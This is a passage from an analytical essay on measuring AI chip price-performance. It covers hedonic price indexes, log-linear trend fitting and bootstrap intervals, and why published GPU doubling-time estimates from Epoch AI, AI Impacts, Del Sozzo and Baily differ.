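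Applying these results to desktop chips alone would have increased the total fall in the PPI for microprocessors from 31% to 39%. The difference would probably have been larger if the economists had also adjusted notebook and server chips. By then, the Bureau had stopped publishing the separate microprocessor index, which ended in March 2015 because it no longer met the criteria for publication. Microprocessors are now part of broader indexes for integrated circuits.

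The Bureau now uses a time-dummy regression for desktop, notebook and server microprocessors. According to Adams and Sawyer, the regression excludes chips more than 15 months old. This is a compromise between using only launch prices and using every listed price. Intel guarantees some business chips for 15 months, so those chips should still be selling in reasonable numbers until then.

A further change took effect with the data for January 2024. A regression on logarithms estimates the average of log prices, which is not the same as the log of the average price, and the gap depends on how widely prices scatter around the regression line. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) gives the corrected formula:

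price change = eᵈ × (τ₂ ÷ τ₁) − 1

Here τ is the average of e raised to each chip's regression error, calculated separately for the two periods. If eᵈ is 0.95 and τ rises from 1.02 to 1.04, the estimated price fall shrinks from 5% to 3.1%.

Adams and Sawyer also tested whether more flexible regressions would do better than the simple time-dummy index. They created large artificial markets with the same statistical properties as Intel's price lists, calculated each index for the whole market, and then recalculated it from small samples. The small-sample time-dummy index came closest to the whole-market results, even those calculated with the more flexible methods. It can be biased, but its estimates vary much less from sample to sample. This matters for AI accelerators because far fewer models are on sale.

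### What official indexes cover

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note*, the Producer Price Index (PPI) measures the prices US producers receive for goods and services made in the country. An accelerator made in Taiwan and imported into the United States belongs in import price indexes instead. The 2024 method change applies to microprocessors, with no mention of GPUs.

An AI server assembled in the United States is closer to what the PPI covers. TechTarget's *Server prices drop while cloud costs rise in PPI data* reports that the index for host computers and servers fell by 3.9% in a single month in 2023. The category combines many kinds of server, so changes in the index are weak evidence about AI hardware prices.

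The Bureau of Labor Statistics has long used hedonic methods for computers, including servers. Its older approach, described in the Bureau's *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, estimated the value of each feature from prices at one point in time. For instance, if a new server costs $3,000 more than the one it replaces but has extra memory worth $5,000, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by $2,000. This method needs current prices for many similar models. According to the Bureau's *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)*, shortages of staff and suitable data have limited its use of hedonics.

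Errors in the server price index matter more for GDP than errors in the chip index. Most chips are parts of other products, so GDP doesn't count them directly, and Byrne and colleagues expected their microprocessor index to barely change real GDP growth. But a server that a cloud company buys counts as investment, so errors in its price index cause errors in real GDP.

The producer price index for data processing and hosting covers cloud computing along with other services, such as managing a company's data. FRED's *Producer Price Index by Industry* puts it at 122.7 in April 2026, compared with 100 in December 2000, an average rise of 0.8% a year over a period in which computing became much cheaper. The index also did not reflect the GPU shortage of early 2026. It fell by 0.5% between December 2025 and March 2026, while the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's price range for one-year H100 contracts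 rose by 36%. GPU rental is only a small part of what the index covers, so the index could not have shown much of that increase.

Cloud companies often keep a price fixed and improve the service, as Intel did with its chips. In 2017, Amazon said a new type of cloud server was 14% faster than its predecessor at the same price, which is equivalent to a 12% fall in the price per unit of performance. The Bureau's economists have tried time-dummy regressions on cloud prices from 2017 to 2019. For Amazon's service, they found changes in only two of eight quarterly comparisons, a fall of 3% and a rise of 7%, and neither was statistically significant. The Bureau's cloud model was still in development when *Hedonic price adjustment techniques* described it.

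Academic work has begun to cover AI more directly. *The Price of Intelligence* discusses price indexes for AI services, and Baily and colleagues compare GPUs by price per TFLOP/s. Their comparison accounts for no aspect of quality except peak speed.

### What a hedonic index could add for AI chips

FLOP/s per dollar doesn't account for a chip's memory capacity, memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. The GB300 is worse value than the GB200 in FP8 FLOP/s per dollar, although it has about 50% more memory. Suppose a regression found that chips with 10% more memory sell for 4% more. At that rate, the GB300's extra memory would raise its price by about 18%. The GB300 costs about 15% more, so the quality-adjusted price would have fallen by about 2%. A variable for connection speed could similarly account for the links that make a 72-GPU rack more useful than separate servers.

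Peak speed would still need to be one of the variables, which brings back the problem of number formats and sparsity. If a GB200 costs $37,200, a Rubin GPU costs $55,000 and b is 1, the quality-adjusted price falls by 8% using FP16 peaks and by 58% using dense FP4 peaks. It falls by 70% if Rubin's sparse FP4 peak is compared with the GB200's dense one. Including several peaks at once would not help much, because they tend to rise together and the regression could not separate their effects.

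Measured performance avoids this and is also what users care about. When SPEC changed its tests, Byrne and colleagues used the old version for each pair of years up to 2005–2006 and the new version after that. An analyst could treat MLPerf the same way if enough chips ran the same test in each pair of years. But only about half of the Intel chips had SPEC scores, and those chips were more expensive on average. MLPerf has similar gaps because companies choose which results to submit.

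The small number of chips is a harder limit. Epoch AI's price-performance series includes 24 accelerators. A two-year regression with variables for speed, memory, bandwidth and connections has six coefficients (a, d and one for each variable), so it needs well over six prices to give a reliable answer. Rental listings could supply thousands of prices, but for the same few chips, so they would add little information about how much buyers pay for memory as opposed to speed.

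Accelerators lack reliable list prices, and even a price index built from perfect transaction prices would include changes in sellers' margins. If a shortage let Nvidia raise its prices by 20%, the index would rise by 20%, other things equal. That is correct for measuring inflation, but a forecaster who wanted to know how fast the technology was improving would have to remove the change in margins.

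## Fitting a trend: which chips, which weights, which years

Analysts usually estimate growth in price-performance with a simpler regression than a hedonic index needs. They calculate performance per dollar for each chip or quarter, take its logarithm and fit a straight line against time. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling adds the same amount, so steady percentage growth becomes a straight line.

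### From a table of chips to a growth rate

Five Nvidia chips are enough to show the steps in fitting a trend. The speeds are dense FP16 peaks, and the prices are estimates, not adjusted for inflation.

| Chip | Year | Price | TFLOP/s | Billion FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | $5,700 | 19 | 3.3 |
| A100 | 2020 | $12,200 | 312 | 25.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | $30,000 | 990 | 33.0 |
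| GB200 | 2024 | $37,200 | 2,500 | 67.2 |
| GB300 | 2025 | $43,100 | 2,500 | 58.0 |

The model is exponential growth, with t as the year:

performance per dollar = α × e^(βt), so ln(performance per dollar) = ln α + βt

Least squares fits the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Here the slope β is 0.325. Growth is e^β − 1, or 38% a year, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β, or 2.1 years.

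The scatter around the line gives β a standard error of 0.053. With only five points, a 90% interval extends 2.35 standard errors each way, from 0.200 to 0.449. That means growth of 22% to 57% a year and a doubling time of 1.5 to 3.5 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues use the same model but approximate the standard error of the doubling time as (ln 2 ÷ β²) times the standard error of β. For these five chips, that would give a symmetric interval of 1.3 to 3.0 years. This approximation works well when β is estimated precisely, but here it makes the upper limit half a year too low.

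A single chip can also change the result. Without the P100, estimated growth falls from 38% to 21% a year, and the doubling time rises to 3.6 years. The P100 is the only chip in the table without tensor cores, so a trend line that starts with it includes the one-time gain from adding them.

### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For this table, a computer would draw five chips at random, allowing repeats, fit a line to them, and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 90% of the resulting growth rates is the 90% interval. In its 2023 hardware report, Epoch AI resampled 33 chips 1,000 times and got a doubling time of 2.1 years, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years.

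Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few data points. For the average of 12 values, Hesterberg's correction uses roughly the 3rd and 97th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th, which widens a 90% interval by about 14%.

A more serious problem is that the method treats every chip as separate evidence. The A800, for example, is essentially an A100 with slower links, made to satisfy export rules. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 102 GPUs come from only 12 chip architectures, and chips that share an architecture tend to lie on the same side of the trend line. Resampling whole generations instead of single chips would account for this and would usually give a wider interval.

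### Every chip, or only some

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, from 2022, fitted three samples from one dataset, all in FP32:

| Sample | Chips | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 |
| GPUs used in machine learning research | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 |
| Best performance per dollar each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 |

Using every chip gives the narrowest interval, but a gaming card rarely bought for AI counts as much as a chip used widely in data centres. The second sample is more relevant to AI but depends on what researchers chose to buy. If they bought average chips in early years and the best ones later, the trend would rise even if no chip on the market improved. Epoch AI suspects this shift explains part of the faster growth, and prefers the estimate of about 2.5 years.

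The trend also depends on what "best" means. Del Sozzo and colleagues pick each year's fastest GPU, whatever its price. The FP16 speed of these GPUs rose by 69% a year, compared with 62% for all Nvidia data-centre GPUs, but their prices rose by 23% a year instead of 15%. Their performance per dollar therefore grew two to three percentage points a year more slowly than that of all Nvidia data-centre GPUs.

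### Launch date or purchase date

Our World in Data (2025) uses each GPU's price at launch, while Epoch AI's 2026 series counts a chip in every quarter when customers bought it. The difference in timing can be large. The H100 began shipping by October 2022, but in Epoch AI's data the average date of spending on the H100 and H200 is mid-2024.

A constant delay between launch and purchase shifts the trend line to the right without changing its slope. If buyers start switching to new chips sooner, growth by purchase date will exceed growth by launch date for a while. Only a series based on purchases can include price cuts after launch.

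### Epoch AI's sales-weighted trend

Epoch AI calculates one figure for each quarter:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

TPP is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The sums cover 24 chips, and the result is an average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by spending. If buyers spend $3 billion on a chip that scores 1 and $1 billion on a chip that scores 5, the average is 2.

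The next table shows the series' 12 quarterly values, calculated from Epoch AI's breakdown by chip and scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. The last column compares each value with a line fitted to all 12.

| Quarter | Spending, billions of 2025 dollars | Blackwell's share | Performance per dollar | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | – | 0.92 | +29% |
| Q2 2023 | 7.7 | – | 0.87 | +10% |
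| Q3 2023 | 11.9 | – | 0.87 | −1% |
| Q4 2023 | 15.5 | – | 0.89 | −7% |
| Q1 2024 | 22.4 | – | 0.94 | −11% |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | – | 0.98 | −17% |
| Q3 2024 | 32.4 | – | 1.03 | −20% |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 | −10% |
| Q1 2025 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 | +1% |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 | +12% |
| Q3 2025 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 | +17% |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 | +9% |

The line rises by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's 90% bootstrap interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling time of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

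The first and last quarters alone give a lower rate. Epoch AI's rounded figures for them are 5.6 × 10¹¹ and 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, a 2.5-fold increase. The 12 quarters span 11 intervals, or 2.75 years, so growth is 2.5^(1/2.75) − 1, or about 40% a year. The fitted line rises threefold over the same period because it starts well below the first quarter's actual figure and ends only slightly below the last quarter's.

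The first quarter was high partly because nearly a third of its spending went on a mixed group of chips that includes most of Google's TPUs, which are priced in the series at procurement cost. By the end of 2023, that group's share had fallen to 13%.

That quarter also has a large effect on the fit. Leaving it out raises the growth rate from 49% to 57%. Epoch AI weights chips by spending within each quarter, but the regression weights every quarter equally, so the early 2023 quarter, with $3.8 billion of spending, counts as much as the late 2025 quarter, with $60 billion. It also has more influence than a quarter near the middle, because points at the ends affect a line's slope most.

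### Nominal or real dollars

Without an adjustment for inflation, Epoch AI's growth rate is 45% a year, a doubling time of 1.9 years. The inflation-adjusted rate is higher because a dollar in 2023 was worth more than a dollar in 2025. The H100's price of $30,000 in early 2023 becomes about $32,500 in late-2025 dollars. This lowers early performance per dollar, so the rise from there is steeper. The two rates are linked by:

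1 + real growth = (1 + nominal growth) × (1 + inflation)

With inflation of 2.8% a year, 1.45 × 1.028 = 1.49.

The choice of price index matters less here than most other choices. The 2026 series uses consumer prices, while Epoch AI used a producer price index for the data industry in an earlier chart of leading Nvidia hardware. Using the US index for data processing and hosting, which rises 0.8% a year, would change the 45% figure to 46%. An index of chip prices would be a poor choice because it falls as chips improve, which would cancel the progress the analyst is trying to measure.

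A company with a fixed cash budget should use the nominal rate. The real rate is better for comparing progress in chips with changes in the price of other goods.

### Start and end years

The 49% combines growth of 6% a year until mid-2024 with roughly a doubling each year after that. Fitting a line to the first eight quarters gives growth of 19% a year, or a doubling time of 4.0 years. Fitting one to the last eight gives 83% a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years, although the two fits share four quarters.

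By the end of the series, price-performance was no longer growing at the doubling pace. It rose only 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about 10%, because most buyers had already switched to Blackwell.

The year a series begins often depends on data quality. Epoch AI starts its series in 2023 because its earlier sales data are sparse, and ends it in 2025 because later estimates are incomplete. Its 2022 study left out GPUs from before 2006, most of which had no stated theoretical performance and were not built for general computing.

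Ideally, a series should begin and end at the same point in the product cycle. Epoch AI's series begins when the H100 was new and ends when Blackwell was well established, which probably raises the estimated growth rate. Extending the series could lower the rate at first. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of the fiscal quarter that closed in July 2026. If price-performance stayed flat for the first three quarters of 2026, the estimated growth rate would fall from 49% to 44%.

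### Why the interval is too narrow

The quarters in Epoch AI's series are not independent. The first two lie above the trend line, the next six below it and the last four above it again. Each quarter's deviation from the line has a correlation of about 0.65 with the next quarter's. A common rough correction for this doubles the standard error, which would widen the interval from 36–66% to about 20–80%. Some of the correlation is artificial, because Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters and Epoch AI interpolates between them.

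Even that correction can't add information about other generations. Nearly all of the growth comes from the change from Hopper to Blackwell, and 12 quarters of data on that one change are little help in predicting how large the next will be.

Resampling quarters also doesn't account for errors in the prices. If total spending stayed the same, pricing both Blackwell chips at the top of Epoch AI's ranges would lower growth to about 44% a year, and pricing them at the bottom would raise it to about 55%. Resampling could not have revealed the Nvidia pricing bug that Epoch AI fixed in January 2026 either.

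### What buyers got and what they could have had

Weighting by sales measures the performance that buyers got for their money, which can change very differently from the best performance available. The best value in Epoch AI's series is Google's TPU v6e, which entered the data in the third quarter of 2024 with a score of 5.7. It was still the best at the end of 2025, when its score had risen to 5.9 solely because of the inflation adjustment. Over the same five quarters, the sales-weighted average more than doubled, from 1.03 to 2.32. But few buyers could have had the TPU at the price used to calculate its score, since Google did not yet sell it.

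The average can also move when no new chip is released. In the second quarter of 2023, it fell by 6%, even though the A100 and H100 both became slightly better value in real terms, because spending on the H100, which scored below the average, had more than doubled.

Government rules can have the same effect. The United States banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, and the chip's share of spending fell from 11% to 4% in one quarter. The average rose 22% that quarter, but it would have risen only 16% if the H20 were excluded from both quarters.

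A shift towards custom chips would have a larger effect. If buyers had moved a tenth of all spending in late 2025 from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, the average would have risen by 15%, equal to four months of growth at the trend rate. Such a shift may be under way. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If TPUs gain a larger share of spending, the average will rise faster even if Nvidia's customers get no more for their money. A forecaster can check for this by also calculating the trend with each company's share of spending held constant.

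## Why published doubling times disagree

Published doubling times for the price-performance of AI chips disagree mostly because researchers used different chips, speeds and prices. The slowest estimate, 5.1 years, comes from Asya Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2020). Epoch AI published the fastest main estimate, 1.7 years, in 2026.

In the table, "ordinary cores" means that the speed excludes tensor cores. Real prices are nominal prices adjusted for inflation.

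| Study | Chips and years | Speed | Price | Weighting | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, market prices | 352 GPUs, 2011–2020 | FP32, ordinary cores | Retail price at each date, real | Best value only | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, release prices | GPUs of all kinds, 2007–2020 | FP32, ordinary cores | Price at release, real | Best value only | 3.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32, ordinary cores | One price per GPU | Equal | 2.46 years |
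| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | FP32, ordinary cores | One price per GPU | Equal | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 top GPUs | FP32, ordinary cores | One price per GPU | Best value only | 2.95 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine learning chips, 2010–2023 | FP32, ordinary cores | Release or cloud price, real | Equal | 2.1 years |
| Rahman, 2024 | Epoch AI's hardware database, to 2024 | FP16 or FP32, ordinary cores | Price at release | Equal | 2.6 years |
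| Baily and colleagues, 2025 | GPUs of all kinds, 2007–2024 | FP32, ordinary cores | Launch price, nominal | None | 2.9 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Dense FP16, tensor cores included | Launch price, nominal | Equal | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | The same 68 GPUs | Dense FP32, tensor cores included | Launch price, nominal | Equal | 2.5 years |
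| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators, 2023–2025 | TPP | Purchase price, real | Spending | 1.7 years |

### A conversion error behind the 4.4 years

Epoch AI's 2022 study lists Bergal's FP32 doubling time as 4.4 years, but that number does not appear in Bergal's report for AI Impacts. Bergal found that the release price of the cheapest FP32 computing fell by about 17% a year, or tenfold in about 12.5 years, which means price-performance doubled about every 3.8 years.

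Epoch AI seems to have read the 17% yearly fall in price as a 17% yearly rise in performance per dollar, since ln 2 ÷ ln 1.17 = 4.4. The same slip reproduces the other two doubling times that it lists for Bergal:

| Speed | Yearly fall in release price per FLOP/s | Doubling time listed by Epoch AI | Doubling time implied by the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 17% | 4.4 years | 3.7 years |
| FP16 | 26% | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
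| FP16 multiply-and-add, including tensor cores | 46% | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |

(The 3.7 years comes from the rounded 17%, and the 3.8 from the rounded 12.5 years.)

With the error corrected, the FP16 estimates agree. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.3 years using the 91 GPUs in its dataset that had FP16 data, the same as Bergal's release prices imply. Epoch AI's claim that GPUs had improved "considerably faster" than earlier work generally found is therefore too strong, at least for FP16.

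The correction widens the disagreement over tensor cores, because the new figure of 1.1 years is even further from Epoch AI's 2.3 than Bergal's original 1.8. Epoch AI already thought 1.8 years was too fast and objected that it rested on only nine data points. The objection is reasonable, because a few chips over about four years can't establish a long trend. But those years also included the arrival of tensor cores, which AI Impacts credits with lowering the price of this kind of computing roughly threefold.

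The nine-point objection does not apply to Bergal's main FP32 estimate, which used 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs. AI Impacts collected these prices from the benchmark site PassMark.

Epoch AI had more success with a 2018 study by the Median Group, which estimated a doubling time of 1.5 years. Epoch AI found problems in the study and reported them to the authors, who made corrections. Epoch AI then included the group's data on 223 GPUs in its own dataset.

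### From 5.1 years to 2.5

Bergal's preferred estimate was not the one based on release prices. AI Impacts considered market prices closer to what people paid, and on those prices the cost of FP32 computing fell tenfold in about 17 years, a doubling time of 5.1 years. Its other results make it possible to trace most of the gap between 5.1 years and Epoch AI's 2.46:

| Change | Doubling time afterwards | Effect |
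|---|---|---|
| Start: market prices, 2011–2020 | 5.1 years | – |
| Use release prices for about the same years | 4.1 years | −1.0 |
| Start in 2007 instead of 2011 | 3.8 years | −0.3 |
| Use Epoch AI's dataset, which runs to 2021 | 3.0 years | −0.8 |
| Count every GPU, not only the best value | 2.5 years | −0.5 |

The choice of price series has the largest effect. A market-price series includes discounts on older cards, which were large in early 2011. The best value then was AMD's Radeon HD 5850, which had launched at $259 and was selling for $185. The market series therefore started about a quarter below the release series. If both had ended at the same level, the lower start alone would have made the market series' yearly price decline about three percentage points slower, which is roughly the difference between the two series' rates.

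Demand from cryptocurrency miners also pushed up market prices from 2017, but this affected the doubling time less than one might expect. When AI Impacts excluded data after 2016, the doubling time was about 4.8 years.

Market prices are the better choice for a hobbyist who buys one card at a time, but they are much less informative about a company that buys thousands of data-centre GPUs. The prices appear to come from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, and AI Impacts acknowledges that bulk buyers may pay different amounts.

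The 0.8-year effect of the dataset combines two changes that we can't separate using the published results. One is the extra period, since Bergal's release data ended during a stretch when the best price had not improved since 2017, while Epoch AI's data continued to 2021 and could include the next generation of gaming cards. Epoch AI's list of hardware speeds gives 30 TFLOP/s in FP32 for Nvidia's RTX 3080, released in September 2020, and 13 for the RTX 2080 Ti from 2018.

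The other change is the selection of chips. AI Impacts suspected that its release data missed many GPUs, but it had some evidence that the data included the cheapest ones. It offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could find a GPU with cheaper FP32 computing than its 2017 minimum, and nobody claimed the money.

Inflation probably does not explain the gap. AI Impacts used 2019 dollars, while Epoch AI doesn't say whether it adjusted its 2022 prices. If it didn't, adjusting for 2% annual inflation would shorten its doubling time for top GPUs from 2.95 to about 2.7 years and widen the gap.

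Epoch AI found that the best-value GPUs on the market improved significantly more slowly in price-performance than the average GPU, which means the average GPU was catching up. A buyer who had always chosen the best-value card would have seen less progress than the 2.46-year doubling time for all GPUs suggests.

### Epoch AI's 2.1 years and 2.6 years

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate falls within the 90% interval of its 2023 estimate. The 2023 estimate was a doubling time of 2.1 years, or growth of 39% a year, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. Rahman's 2024 analysis found growth of about 30% a year, which is a doubling time of about 2.6 years.

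The 2023 estimate also depends on an unusual mix of prices. Epoch AI used release prices where it could find them and spread each price over two years. For TPUs and other chips without a clear release price, it used Google Cloud's rental price from July 2023 and assumed that 40% of it was profit.

Suppose a chip rents for $1 an hour. With a 40% margin, the cost is $0.60 an hour, or about $10,500 over the 17,520 hours in two years, and the method treats this as the chip's price. If the true margin were 60%, the equivalent price would be about $7,000 and the chip's performance per dollar would be 1.5 times as high. At 39% growth a year, that difference equals 15 months of progress. An error of this size for chips near the end of the series could noticeably change the trend.

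### Epoch AI's 30% against Del Sozzo's 41%

The best-documented disagreement is over 16-bit performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their own yearly growth rates with Epoch AI's. The price column in this table follows from the other two:

| Study and format | Speed | Implied price of a chip | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, FP16 | +36% | +5% | +30% |
| Del Sozzo, dense FP16 | +62% | +15% | +41% |
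| Epoch AI, FP32 | +28% | −2% | +30% |
| Del Sozzo, dense FP32 | +51% | +15% | +31% |

Rahman (2024) reports the 36% in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. The implied prices are rough because neither study had prices for all the chips whose speed it measured.

The two studies differ much more on growth in speed than on growth in speed per dollar. In FP16, the chips in Del Sozzo's study gained speed far more quickly, but their prices also rose more quickly, which offsets over half of the difference. Speed per dollar still grew 41% a year in Del Sozzo's study and 30% in the other, giving doubling times of 2.0 and 2.6 years. In FP32, the faster rise in prices offsets nearly all of the difference in speed growth.

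Del Sozzo and colleagues write that some analyses found growth rates for FP16 speed 26 to 37 percentage points lower than their own. The 37-point gap is between their sparse rate of 73% and Epoch AI's dense rate of 36%, but the like-for-like gap is 26 points.

**Which devices count.** Del Sozzo and colleagues say that Epoch AI's studies cover 170 very different devices and so give rarely used chips too much weight. The list of chips behind Epoch AI's speed trend supports this, as it includes workstation cards, Chinese accelerators and chips that companies designed for their own use. Meta's first MTIA chip, from 2023, has an FP32 speed of 1.6 TFLOP/s, the same as Nvidia's GTX 580, a gaming card from 2010. Each counts as much as an H100 in a trend that weights every chip equally.

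The criticism is weaker for price-performance, because that calculation requires a price for each chip. Epoch AI's 2023 price-performance trend used 33 chips, fewer than Del Sozzo's 68. But it included gaming cards, whose prices have risen much less than those of data-centre GPUs.

**Studies differ on whether tensor cores belong in the same series as ordinary cores.** Epoch AI fits a separate trend for each. Del Sozzo and colleagues use a chip's ordinary-core speed until tensor cores become available for the number format, then switch to tensor-core speed. From the P100 in 2016 to the H100 in 2022, FP16 speed on ordinary cores grew by about 35% a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's rate for all hardware, whereas a series that switches to tensor cores grew by 84% a year.

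By a rough calculation, this choice could account for more than the whole gap between Del Sozzo's price-performance trend and Epoch AI's. The H100's tensor cores are about 7.6 times as fast in FP16 as its ordinary cores. Removing a gain of that size from Del Sozzo's 18-year series would lower growth from 41% to about 26% a year and raise the doubling time from 2.0 to 3.0 years. Epoch AI's rate is higher than that, at 30%, probably because its data include gaming cards.

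Epoch AI's current data do not cleanly separate ordinary cores from tensor cores. The H100 appears in the ordinary FP16 series at 130 TFLOP/s and in the tensor series at 990. The B200 appears in both at 2,200. Nvidia's flagship therefore appears to become 17 times as fast in 18 months in the ordinary series, but 2.2 times as fast in the tensor series. If the 36% trend used the same entries, it already includes some of the gain from tensor cores.

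Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for combining ordinary and tensor cores in a single series because the two compete for space on the chip. A designer can shrink one to make room for the other, as Nvidia did when it cut the B300's FP64 cores. A trend based only on ordinary cores would include the performance lost in such a trade but not the tensor-core performance gained. The argument is a good one when applied to AI chips, since they now do nearly all their useful arithmetic on tensor cores.

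The argument for separate trends is that a new kind of circuit, such as the tensor core, gives a one-time gain that forecasters shouldn't expect to recur. Another Epoch AI publication, which introduces its hardware database, separates the growth in raw speed, around 20% a year, from the improvements due to tensor cores and shorter number formats.

Del Sozzo's series contains another one-time gain. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the study uses their FP32 speed for earlier years. Del Sozzo and colleagues defend this on the grounds that older chips had to emulate 16-bit arithmetic in software. But the switch still halves the number of bits once, which doubles the speed. Spread over 18 years, that doubling adds about five percentage points to annual growth and shortens the doubling time by about a quarter of a year.

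Adjusting for inflation and counting sparse peak performance would both widen the gap between Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% annual growth rate and Rahman's 30%. Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal dollars. At 2.5% inflation, their rate becomes 44% in real terms, a doubling time of 1.9 years. Epoch AI's 2023 and 2026 estimates are already in real terms, and if Rahman's is too, the gap grows from 11 percentage points to 14. Counting sparse peaks raises Del Sozzo's nominal rate to 50% and shortens the doubling time from 2.0 to 1.7 years, but few models can use the extra speed.

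### Baily's 24% against Del Sozzo's 31%

Del Sozzo and colleagues report three yearly rates from Baily and colleagues: a 24% decline in the price of a TFLOP/s, 23% growth in speed and a 1% decline in the price of a GPU. These seem inconsistent. If the 24% decline is an ordinary percentage change, speed per dollar rises 31.6% a year, almost the same as Del Sozzo's 31.3% in FP32. But 23% more speed at a 1% lower price raises speed per dollar by only 24%.

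The three rates are consistent because the 24% is a logarithmic rate, and the other two are as well. For the 2007 and 2024 GPUs that Baily and colleagues compare, the yearly logarithmic rates are:

- Speed: ln(15.1 ÷ 0.3) ÷ 17 = 0.23
- Price: ln(299 ÷ 349) ÷ 17 = −0.01
- Price per TFLOP/s: −0.01 − 0.23 = −0.24

Logarithmic rates add exactly, so there is no contradiction. Speed per dollar rises by 27% a year in ordinary percentage terms. The 31.6% figure comes from reading a logarithmic rate as an ordinary one, so its close match with Del Sozzo's 31.3% is a coincidence.

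Converting Del Sozzo's FP32 rates to the same form gives a fair comparison:

| Logarithmic rate per year | Baily and colleagues | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +23% | +41% |
| Price of a GPU | −1% | +14% |
| Speed per dollar | +24% | +27% |

The results are close, although the hardware, prices and speed gains behind them differ greatly. Baily's two GPUs are priced like gaming cards, while the cheapest GPU in Del Sozzo's price data cost $1,300. Gaming cards gained speed at a steady price. Data-centre GPUs gained speed much faster, partly because of tensor cores, but their prices also rose a good deal.

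Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Baily and colleagues' source, the online database TechPowerUp, mixes mobile, desktop, workstation and data-centre GPUs and mainly lists speeds for ordinary cores. They are right that this makes the database a poor measure of progress in AI chips. This flaw matters less for Baily and colleagues' broader question of how generative AI might affect productivity, but their 24% figure should not be used to forecast the cost of training a model.

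### Del Sozzo's 2.0 years against Epoch AI's 1.7

These two recent estimates differ in nearly every choice, but two adjustments account for the gap. The first is to use nominal dollars, which lowers Epoch AI's 2026 growth rate from 49% to 45% a year and raises the doubling time from 1.7 to 1.9 years. The second is to score the GB300 by its FP16 speed instead of the FP4 speed used in its TPP. This lowers growth in the last three quarters of the series and reduces the nominal trend to about 37% a year, a doubling time of 2.2 years.

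Epoch AI's trend is then slightly slower than Del Sozzo's, but the remaining difference of 0.2 years means little because Epoch AI's series covers only three years and essentially one change of hardware generation.

Epoch AI's 2026 method also avoids the main fault that Del Sozzo and colleagues found in Epoch's earlier work. It weights chips by spending, so rarely used devices have almost no influence, and it uses TPP, which accounts for tensor-core speeds.

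### Changing one choice at a time

Studies always differ in several ways at once. To isolate the effect of one choice, an analyst can change only that choice and recalculate a single trend. The next table does this for Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend for 68 GPUs and for the line through five Nvidia chips from the previous section (P100, A100, H100, GB200 and GB300). Both baselines use dense FP16 peak performance, including tensor cores, and nominal prices. The table gives two decimal places to show small effects, although the estimates are not that accurate.

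| Change | Del Sozzo's 68 GPUs | Five Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 years | 2.14 years |
| Count sparse peaks | 1.72 (−0.31) | 1.74 (−0.40) |
| Use the shortest format on each chip | – | 1.41 (−0.73) |
| Use TPP | – | 1.96 (−0.17) |
| Use FP32, tensor cores included | 2.55 (+0.52) | 2.12 (−0.02) |
| Use FP32 on ordinary cores only | – | about 20 (+18) |
| Adjust for inflation of 2.5% a year | 1.89 (−0.14) | 1.98 (−0.15) |
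| Use only the fastest GPU of each year | 2.17 (+0.14) | – |
| Price both Blackwell chips at the top of their ranges | – | 2.24 (+0.10) |
| End with the H100 in 2022 | – | 1.73 (−0.41) |
| Start with the A100 in 2020 | – | 3.58 (+1.44) |
| Ignore price and measure speed alone | 1.43 (−0.60) | 1.24 (−0.90) |

Leaving out tensor cores has by far the largest effect. On ordinary cores, the P100 delivers 1.6 billion FP32 operations per second per dollar of its price, and the GB300 delivers 1.9 billion. By this measure, the price-performance of Nvidia's flagship chips barely improved in nine years. People who train AI models would reject that conclusion, which is a strong reason not to use ordinary FP32 speeds for data-centre chips.

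The effect is much smaller for gaming cards. Epoch AI lists the RTX 4090's FP16 tensor speed as four times its ordinary FP32 speed, compared with 15 times for the H100. Epoch AI's 2022 and 2023 studies could find doubling times of 2.1 to 2.5 years without counting tensor cores because their samples contained gaming cards, whose ordinary cores kept getting cheaper.

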